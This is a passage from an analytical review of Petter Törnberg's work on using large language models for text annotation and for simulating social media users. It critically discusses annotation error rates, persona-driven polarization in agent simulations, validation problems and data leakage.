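These results are compatible with Törnberg's. Guessing a party is easier with broad knowledge of politics, which GPT-4 has and a small classifier lacks. "Exemplar" is a specialist term whose definition the researchers chose, and a classifier trained on their labels can learn what they count as one. Some of DistilBERT's lead may come from learning the coders' habits, an advantage Törnberg designed his test to remove. But this seems unlikely to explain missing nine exemplars in ten.

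Törnberg replied that critics were largely right to call LLMs subjective, opaque and prone to misunderstanding, but that human coders often have the same faults. Social scientists manage those faults with written definitions, several coders and checks on agreement, and he thought they should treat LLMs the same way. This is a persuasive answer about bias, but a weaker one to the complaint that OpenAI keeps changing its models, which may make a study impossible to repeat six months later. He largely agreed with his critics about that problem.

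### Rules for annotation, and what newer models changed

By then Törnberg thought LLM annotation had become "something of an academic Wild West". *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Törnberg, 2024) lists nine pieces of advice, centred on a repeated process. People and the LLM label the same small set of texts, then the researcher looks at where they disagree, clarifies the definitions and the prompt, and tries again. The human labels are not assumed to be correct, because the LLM's may turn out to be better.

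Once the prompt is final, the researcher tests it on new texts that people have labelled. Using those texts to improve the prompt would inflate the score. Törnberg put the practical minimum at 20 to 30 texts per category. He also warned against relying on accuracy alone. If 90% of messages are harmless, a model that labels every message harmless is 90% accurate but misses all the harmful ones. Researchers should test each language separately and read the mislabelled texts to see whether the errors could distort the study's conclusions.

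He recommended using an open model with publicly known training data and running a fixed version of it on the researcher's own computers. He advised giving the model an "I don't know" option and rewording the prompt to see whether the labels change. He wrote a 2024 paper with Christopher Barrie and Elli Palaiologou on scoring how stable the labels are when the prompt is reworded.

His own GPT-4 study falls short of some of this advice. It relied on a proprietary model and required the model to guess for every tweet. He also advised against validating an LLM on public databases, because it may have seen the answers, and his party test has a similar weakness. But he thought people often overstated this risk. In his view, having the test texts in the training data does no harm if the texts the researcher wants to label are there too.

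The March 2023 version of GPT-4 that he tested is long out of date. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 models, up to GPT-5.5, with human coders on tasks from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their agreement with one another averaged 0.61, where 1 is perfect, and every model except the oldest had an agreement with the coders of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the coders' agreement with one another averaged only 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44.

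Models and people also had trouble with the same texts, which suggests that vague definitions often caused the difficulty. When the three researchers rewrote one set of instructions, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. This supports Törnberg's advice to use disagreements to improve the definitions. However, the human standard was modest, because the coders were the three researchers themselves, doctoral students who had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. A practised team would probably have agreed more.

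Researchers can draw wrong conclusions even when a model labels most texts correctly. Suppose a researcher uses a model to compare two groups of 1,000 tweets, each with 100 hostile ones. The model misses 20 hostile tweets in the first group and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones in the second. It has labelled 97.5% of the tweets correctly, but the researcher counts 80 hostile tweets in the first group and 130 in the second, and reports a statistically significant difference that does not exist.

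Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from LLMs lead to wrong conclusions. They tested 2,361 hypotheses across 37 annotation tasks. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with reference labels, mostly from people, and then with labels from 18 LLMs under several prompts. With the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. GPT-4o's 31% is the average of its rate of false alarms (26%) and the rate at which the test missed or reversed real differences (36%).

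Törnberg's data for guessing political parties were among the riskiest, with error rates above 65% for some models. Faulty human labels can't explain these error rates, because the parties are known.

The 31% still needs careful interpretation, because Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it fell on the other side of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A tiny change in the labels can push a borderline result across that threshold, and borderline results were the least reliable. The study also predates the newest models that Nakamura and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.5. But more recently, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, also found that conclusions could depend on the choice of model, which could turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

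They also note that a stable model can be consistently wrong. Törnberg had described stability tests as a "useful shortcut" for judging whether a model can do a task, which was too generous. People still need to label some of the texts. Researchers can use a random sample of human-labelled texts to correct the statistics, but the corrected estimates are less precise. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections reduced false alarms but made researchers miss more real effects. In their tests, using 100 human labels and no LLM kept false alarms to around 10%.

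### Five hundred simulated users

Törnberg's other early use of LLMs was closer to his training. The agents in his 2022 model of polarization could copy opinions but not talk. In October 2023 he published a simulation in which an LLM wrote the agents' posts. His co-authors were Diliara Valeeva and Justus Uitermark in Amsterdam and Christopher Bail, a sociologist at Duke University. Bail had led a 2018 study which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. Törnberg gave the ILLC as his address, but in April he had given the social science institute AISSR, so he most likely changed institutes in between.

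In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023), Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues asked whether a news feed could bring political opponents into contact without making them more hostile. They modelled 500 agents on Twitter users who had answered the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. A program turned each person's answers into a short description, or persona, with details such as age, religion, vote and feelings about politicians. GPT-3.5 added a name, hobbies and other traits. The survey answers also determined how often an agent posted and which news outlets it saw. Most of the agents had no party and never discussed politics online.

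Each run covered roughly one day, with news from 1 July 2020. Some agents chose a story and posted a comment on it. Others then came online one at a time, looked at their feed, liked posts and replied. Their reactions changed what the next agent saw.

The researchers compared three feeds. The first showed agents only posts from the 30 accounts they followed, which tended to share their politics. The second drew on everybody's posts. Both put the posts with the most likes and comments at the top. The third also drew on everybody's posts, but used a bridging algorithm, which is meant to raise posts that appeal across political camps. It ranked each post by its likes from the party opposed to its author's, so a Republican's post rose only if Democrats liked it.

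To measure contact between the parties, they used the E–I index:

(*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

where *E* is the number of interactions across party lines and *I* the number within a party. It runs from −1, when all interactions stay within a party, to 1, when all of them cross. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives the share that crosses. An index of 0.33 therefore means (1 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.665, or about two thirds, while −0.89 means about 5.5%. An automated tool, Perspective API, scored how rude or disrespectful the messages were.

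| Feed | Toxicity | E–I index, comments | Comments across party lines | E–I index, likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 0.09 | −0.89 | 5.5% | −0.97 |
| All accounts | 0.13 | −0.70 | 15% | −0.78 |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 0.33 | 66.5% | −0.18 |

Opening the feed to everyone brought somewhat more contact between the camps and much more hostility. Agents replied to posts that upset them, and their replies pushed those posts higher in the feed. This fits Törnberg's earlier warning that more contact can deepen the conflict. With the bridging feed, most comments crossed party lines, and toxicity was lower than with the other two feeds. The top posts tended to be about subjects that cut across the divide, such as LGBTQ representation in country music.

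Some of this follows from the prompt, which told agents to pick a thread that would provoke an emotional reaction and allowed them to swear, lie and make personal attacks. The second feed was about as toxic as American Twitter, but with such a prompt the match is weak evidence that the agents were realistic. The differences between the three feeds are more informative, because all three used the same prompt.

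The bridging result may also be partly due to the sample having more Democrats than Republicans. Republican posts could collect more likes from the other side and rise to the top, where there were more Democrats to comment on them. The researchers gave one figure per feed without margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether 0.07 is really lower than 0.09.

The four researchers acknowledged many of the simulation's limits. It had only 500 agents and covered a single day, and the agents could not learn how the algorithm worked and adapt their posts to it, as real users do. Companies also train LLMs to be more polite than people on social media, and the models may portray some groups poorly. They presented the simulation as a way to explore possible outcomes before anyone experiments on people, much like the thought experiments Törnberg had defended in his thesis.

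The team said the most obvious limitation was that no human judges had checked the output. They planned to have people rate how realistic the conversations were in a later version. Törnberg could check GPT-4's guesses about senators against a public record, but the team had only another program's toxicity score and a count of who had replied to whom to assess these conversations.

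## Simulations with Maik Larooij and doubts about the method

In 2025 Törnberg returned to simulated social media with Maik Larooij, a researcher at the ILLC. In April they submitted a review in which they questioned whether simulations with LLM agents are trustworthy. In August they published a simulation of this kind.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) asked whether design changes could fix three common faults of platforms: people mostly follow their own side, a small elite gets most of the attention, and extreme voices carry further than moderate ones. Christopher Bail, Törnberg's co-author on the 2023 simulation, calls the last of these the "social media prism". When people disproportionately see posts from the most extreme members of each camp, politics looks more hostile than it is.

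### Ten thousand steps on a small platform

Törnberg and Larooij built 500 agents from answers to the American National Election Studies, much as in 2023, this time using GPT-4o-mini to play them. In the earlier simulation each agent was given a list of accounts to follow, but these agents chose for themselves, so the network was one of the results.

At each of 10,000 steps, the program picks one agent at random and shows it ten posts. Five are by accounts the agent follows. The other five are by accounts it doesn't follow, and are more likely to be posts with many reposts. The agent can repost something or write its own post about one of ten news headlines. If it reposts, it sees the author's short biography and follower count and decides whether to follow them.

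Over five runs, the E–I index of the follower network averaged −0.84, so only about 8% of ties between partisans crossed party lines. The two researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes. It is the average gap in followers between two randomly picked accounts, divided by twice the average number of followers. It is 0 if all accounts have the same number and approaches 1 as a single account gets all the followers. Four accounts with 0, 0, 0 and 8 followers have a Gini coefficient of 0.75. In the simulation, it was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts, and most posts received none.

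The evidence for the prism was much weaker. The correlation between an agent's extremity and its number of followers was 0.11, so extremity accounted for about 1% of the variation in followers. In one run the correlation was only 0.01. Larooij and Törnberg called the correlation weak but still counted the prism among the faults that their model reproduced, which gave the model more credit than the evidence supported.

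They then tried six interventions. The table gives the number of followers that the most popular agent collected, averaged over five runs.

| Version | What it changes | Followers of the top agent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 203 |
| Chronological | Shows strangers' newest posts, not their most popular | 56 |
| Downplay Dominant | Favours posts with few reposts | 132 |
| Boost Out-Partisan | Favours posts by political opponents | 188 |
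| Bridging Attributes | Favours posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | 168 |
| Hide Social Statistics | Hides repost and follower counts | 190 |
| Hide Biography | Hides biographies when agents decide whom to follow | 192 |

The chronological feed reduced inequality the most, cutting the Gini coefficient to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, because popular posts no longer got extra exposure. But agents still followed others on their own side, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggested that extreme posts may stand out more in a chronological feed.

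Bridging was the only intervention that substantially weakened that link. It also moved the E–I index to −0.74, which means about 13% of ties crossed party lines. One of the five baseline runs reached −0.74 with no intervention, so the gain is small compared with the ordinary variation between runs. Bridging slightly raised inequality because a narrow set of high-scoring posts got much of the attention. Showing agents more posts by opponents had almost no effect, since they kept reposting their own side.

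The 2023 and 2025 bridging feeds worked differently, so the 2025 result is not necessarily a retreat from 2023, when a bridging feed brought the index for comments to 0.33. The 2023 feed ranked posts by their likes from the opposing party. The 2025 feed used software that scores the wording of a post, so a thoughtful post that no opponent liked could rank above a blunt one that opponents loved. The 2023 rule also ranked the whole feed, while the 2025 rule chose only the five posts by strangers. The 2025 index counted follows instead of comments.

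Larooij and Törnberg described their interventions as upper bounds, more extreme than any company would adopt. That description is doubtful for the four interventions that changed the feed, because they left half of it as it was.

### What produced the divisions

In their discussion, the two wrote that the faults had arisen "in the absence of recommendation algorithms". That isn't accurate for the baseline, where the program filled half of every feed with strangers' posts selected for their popularity. This is a simple recommendation algorithm, and it rewards engagement.

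The chronological version is a better test because it drops the engagement ranking. Partisan separation persisted, so it did not depend on that ranking. Inequality also persisted but was much milder, with the top agent at 56 followers instead of 203. The ranking therefore produced much of the inequality that the paper attributes to the basic architecture of posting, reposting and following.

Törnberg and Larooij's preferred explanation was a feedback loop in which agents repost what provokes them, reposts introduce authors to new followers, and the resulting network determines what everyone sees next. If this is right, changing how posts are ranked would not fix the underlying cause.

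Törnberg himself helped to undermine this explanation a year later. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) kept the same platform and rules and changed only the personas. They removed political statements in stages, first the lists of people and groups an agent loves or hates, then its party, then its vote in 2020. Agents kept their ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the problems they considered most important.

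With full personas, almost no ties crossed party lines, even though this version of the feed promoted posts by opponents. Removing the love and hate lists alone changed little, but removing party identity as well had a large effect. With all three layers removed, the share of cross-party ties came close to the 21.5% another study had found among American legislators on Twitter. Removing the same statements only from the biographies that other agents read had little effect, so the agents' own instructions mattered more than how others saw them. Results were consistent across four models, including the newer GPT-5.4 mini.

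The agents exaggerated partisan hostility even before they interacted. In a questionnaire, every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents described Democrats in similar terms. The gap between the agents' ratings of the two parties was about 15 points wider than among the survey respondents they represented.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from turning survey answers into instructions. A survey records people's opinions but not how much they care about them. Someone who rates Donald Trump at 5 out of 100 may rarely think about him, but the agent's prompt includes "You hate Donald Trump" before every decision. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to the personas did not reduce the influence of politics on the agents.

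This considerably weakens the 2025 conclusion about echo chambers. The interventions may have failed because the personas limited how the agents could respond, rather than because platforms cannot be fixed. The later study did not measure how unequally followers were distributed, so it does not affect the finding about that inequality. It also did not identify a correct persona, since no version matched every benchmark. With all three layers removed, 46% of Democratic agents said they would follow an opponent, whereas 33% of liberals did so in a study of real Twitter users.

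### Echo chambers from a simple rule

Törnberg's paper on echo chambers, published in *PLoS ONE* in May 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about architecture without using LLMs. It simulates 2,000 agents, each with a fixed opinion of 0 or 1, scattered at random over 20 communities. An agent meets ten members of its community, and if the proportion who share its opinion is at or below a threshold, θ (theta), it moves to another community. The new community is chosen at random, regardless of the opinions held there.

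At a threshold of 0.1, an agent leaves only if at most one of the ten agrees with it. In a perfectly mixed community, the chance of this is

(1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 1.1%

because one of the 1,024 possible combinations contains no agreeing member and ten contain exactly one. If the threshold is just below 0.1, only the combination with none counts, and the chance drops to about 0.1%. Over 50 rounds, the higher rate would lead about 42% of agents to leave at least once, compared with about 5% at the lower rate, even if the communities stayed perfectly mixed.

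Each departure from a community leaves the remaining members who share the leaver's opinion slightly more outnumbered and therefore more likely to leave. The communities become almost completely segregated at thresholds of around 0.1, whereas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods needs about 0.3.

Törnberg then added a filter bubble by guaranteeing that some of each agent's contacts agreed with it. Segregation fell, because agents who met enough allies stayed in mixed communities. This follows almost directly from the rule, though it sounds paradoxical. With ten contacts and a threshold of 0.1, two guaranteed allies are enough to stop an agent from ever leaving. Data would be needed to show whether real users are so easily satisfied.

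His evidence from r/MensRights concerns only the assumption about leaving. Of the quarter of users whose language was closest to what was typical for the group, 13.5% left, compared with 20% of the most distant quarter. Törnberg acknowledged that the users who left may have disagreed with the group or may simply have wanted to discuss other things.

The model has a practical advantage over the 2025 simulation because a reader can find the step that produces the result and dispute it. Larooij and Törnberg had written that their feedback loop would have been hard to capture without LLMs. That may be true of the language and emotion in it, but segregation and runaway popularity are among the oldest results of simple models.

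### What a realistic agent proves

In their review *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) recalled that agent-based models had lost ground in social science because their agents were too simple and because researchers rarely checked the models against the real world. They concluded that LLMs, which seem to solve the first problem, may make the second one worse.

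Modellers can explain an agent's action by the rule they wrote for it, but nobody can trace an LLM's decision through billions of parameters in the same way, and the same prompt may produce a different decision next time. Many of the studies in the review relied on face validity, meaning that the output looked plausible, or on outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism under study.

The platform simulation has the same weakness. It reproduces familiar patterns, and the two researchers said they did not aim to match real distributions. But Törnberg had argued in his thesis that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, and the later experiment with personas showed how much this mattered.

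Other researchers have taken up the complaint. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis", citing the review, and compares simulated comments with what real users did. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulation of 30 months of a technology forum on Voat, a Reddit-like site. The simulation used Voat's original links and rates of growth and departure.

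Defenders of the method share some of these worries but are more hopeful. Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Simulating Subjects*, argue that LLMs learn the perspectives and styles of many social groups from online text, which suggests they could simulate realistic, culturally situated people. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, call LLMs promising tools for political and social science, provided researchers use them to learn about real people and validate the output. Larooij and Törnberg also see promise in the method. The two sides mostly disagree about how much a simulation can establish before researchers have validated it.

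### Have the models read the answer?

LLMs have probably been trained on Schelling's work, a problem that his own simulated agents never had. Christopher Barrie, a sociologist at New York University, and Törnberg raised this problem with an experiment by three researchers in London and Copenhagen in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025). Data leakage here means that a model's training data already contains the result that an experiment is supposed to discover.

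The experiment used the naming game, in which two LLM agents each pick a symbol without seeing the other's choice. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't, then meet other partners. After many rounds the whole population uses the same symbol, although nobody coordinates it. The three researchers interpreted this as a social convention emerging spontaneously.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the code made agents drop their other options after a match, which favoured agreement from the start. They also gave 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times whether the rules resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was the best move, but their predictions of the ending were less reliable. An agent that reasons its way to a convention and one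 that recites a textbook would be "observationally equivalent", meaning that they would look the same from outside.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their experiment well. When questioned, the models all identified the game as one against a single opponent, not a population. If every pair had followed the textbook advice to stick to its first successful symbol, different pairs would have settled on different symbols and the population would never have agreed. Small committed minorities could also overturn an established convention, which agents following a fixed script should have resisted. And populations developed a collective preference for certain symbols even when agents tested alone had none.

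Barrie and Törnberg had shown that the models recognized the game, but not that this recognition drove their choices. For this experiment the reply is the stronger argument, since an agent can't learn from a textbook which of two arbitrary letters will win. Barrie and Törnberg's warning applies more strongly where the literature predicts the outcome. An LLM that plays a "strong Democrat" on a Twitter-like platform was almost certainly trained on text about echo chambers, so Törnberg's own simulation is more vulnerable to the objection than the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg added that a similar problem arises with people, since economics students are more likely to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

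### Sounding human and saying the right thing

The 2023 team planned to have people judge whether the agents' conversations seemed realistic. By 2025 Törnberg and Bail no longer thought such judgments were enough, because people overlook subtle differences. With Barrie and two researchers in Zurich, they developed a "computational Turing test", in which a program instead of a person tries to tell human text from AI text.

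In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models write one-sentence replies to real messages from X, Reddit and Bluesky, imitating particular users. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and AI replies and tested it on new ones. When the models worked from a persona, the usual method in simulations, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

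Adding ten examples of the user's own replies lowered detection accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Persona descriptions made almost no difference, and further training on users' posts sometimes made the text easier to detect. Even with the best methods, accuracy remained at about 70–80%. Toxicity and emotional tone were among the differences that persisted.

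As the replies became harder to detect, they also became less like what the user had actually written. The researchers measured closeness in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical, and on Reddit the median fell from 0.25 to 0.20. They also generated 20 replies to each message and picked the one that sounded most human and the one closest to the real reply. The two picks were the same only 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

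Most of the models were small, and none was a leading commercial system, so the percentages may not hold for newer models. The low scores for meaning are hard to interpret, because two people who answer the same post often say different things. A simulation could also still be useful when its agents' prose is detectable, since an agent that uses too few emojis could still follow the right accounts. But the result is evidence against the common assumption that a model given a persona will talk like the person described.

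### Tools for thinking

Törnberg and Uitermark place these objections in a longer history in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, an essay published in *Sociologica* in August 2026. They contrast the complexity of bird flocks with that of social life, which anthropologists call complex because its meanings are ambiguous and keep changing. People also read theories about themselves and may change their behaviour as a result.

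LLM agents can discuss and reinterpret norms, so modellers who use them might have to take meaning seriously. But in the essay, the two researchers warn of "theory leakage", in which a simulation merely re-enacts published findings, and of agents that reproduce the dominant views in their training data. They also argue that such simulations do nothing to explain how institutions and historical inequalities shape people's interactions. They would accept the simulations as "tools for thinking", which raise questions, but not as "tools for knowing".

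They make the same criticism of Schelling. His model takes two groups and their preferences for granted, although a study of real segregation would have to explain both. Törnberg had published his own extension of Schelling's model three months earlier. The positions are compatible if that paper is a thought experiment, and it does describe its mechanism as plausible rather than proven. The 2025 simulation suggested that platforms may need a fundamental redesign, which relies on more trust in the simulation than the essay's argument supports.

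In *Towards a Post-Social Media Studies*, Törnberg and Rogers argue that social media is moving away from its old model, in which people share things with their contacts. Feeds increasingly select posts by users' interests instead of by whom they follow, generative AI floods the platforms with synthetic content, and users retreat into semi-private spaces. They expect social media to split into platforms that broadcast what an algorithm selects, small communities, and communication mediated by AI.

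If the argument is right, the 2025 simulation describes a kind of platform that is declining, because its feedback loop depends on people following one another. The model of people leaving communities would fit the semi-private groups better, and it predicts that many of those groups will sort themselves by opinion.

In *From the platform society to the AI society* (2026), Törnberg and Uitermark extend the concern to research. They argue that platform companies enclosed social interaction and that AI companies are now enclosing the infrastructure of thought and knowledge. They call for audits of how companies align their models and for better documentation by researchers who rely on those models.
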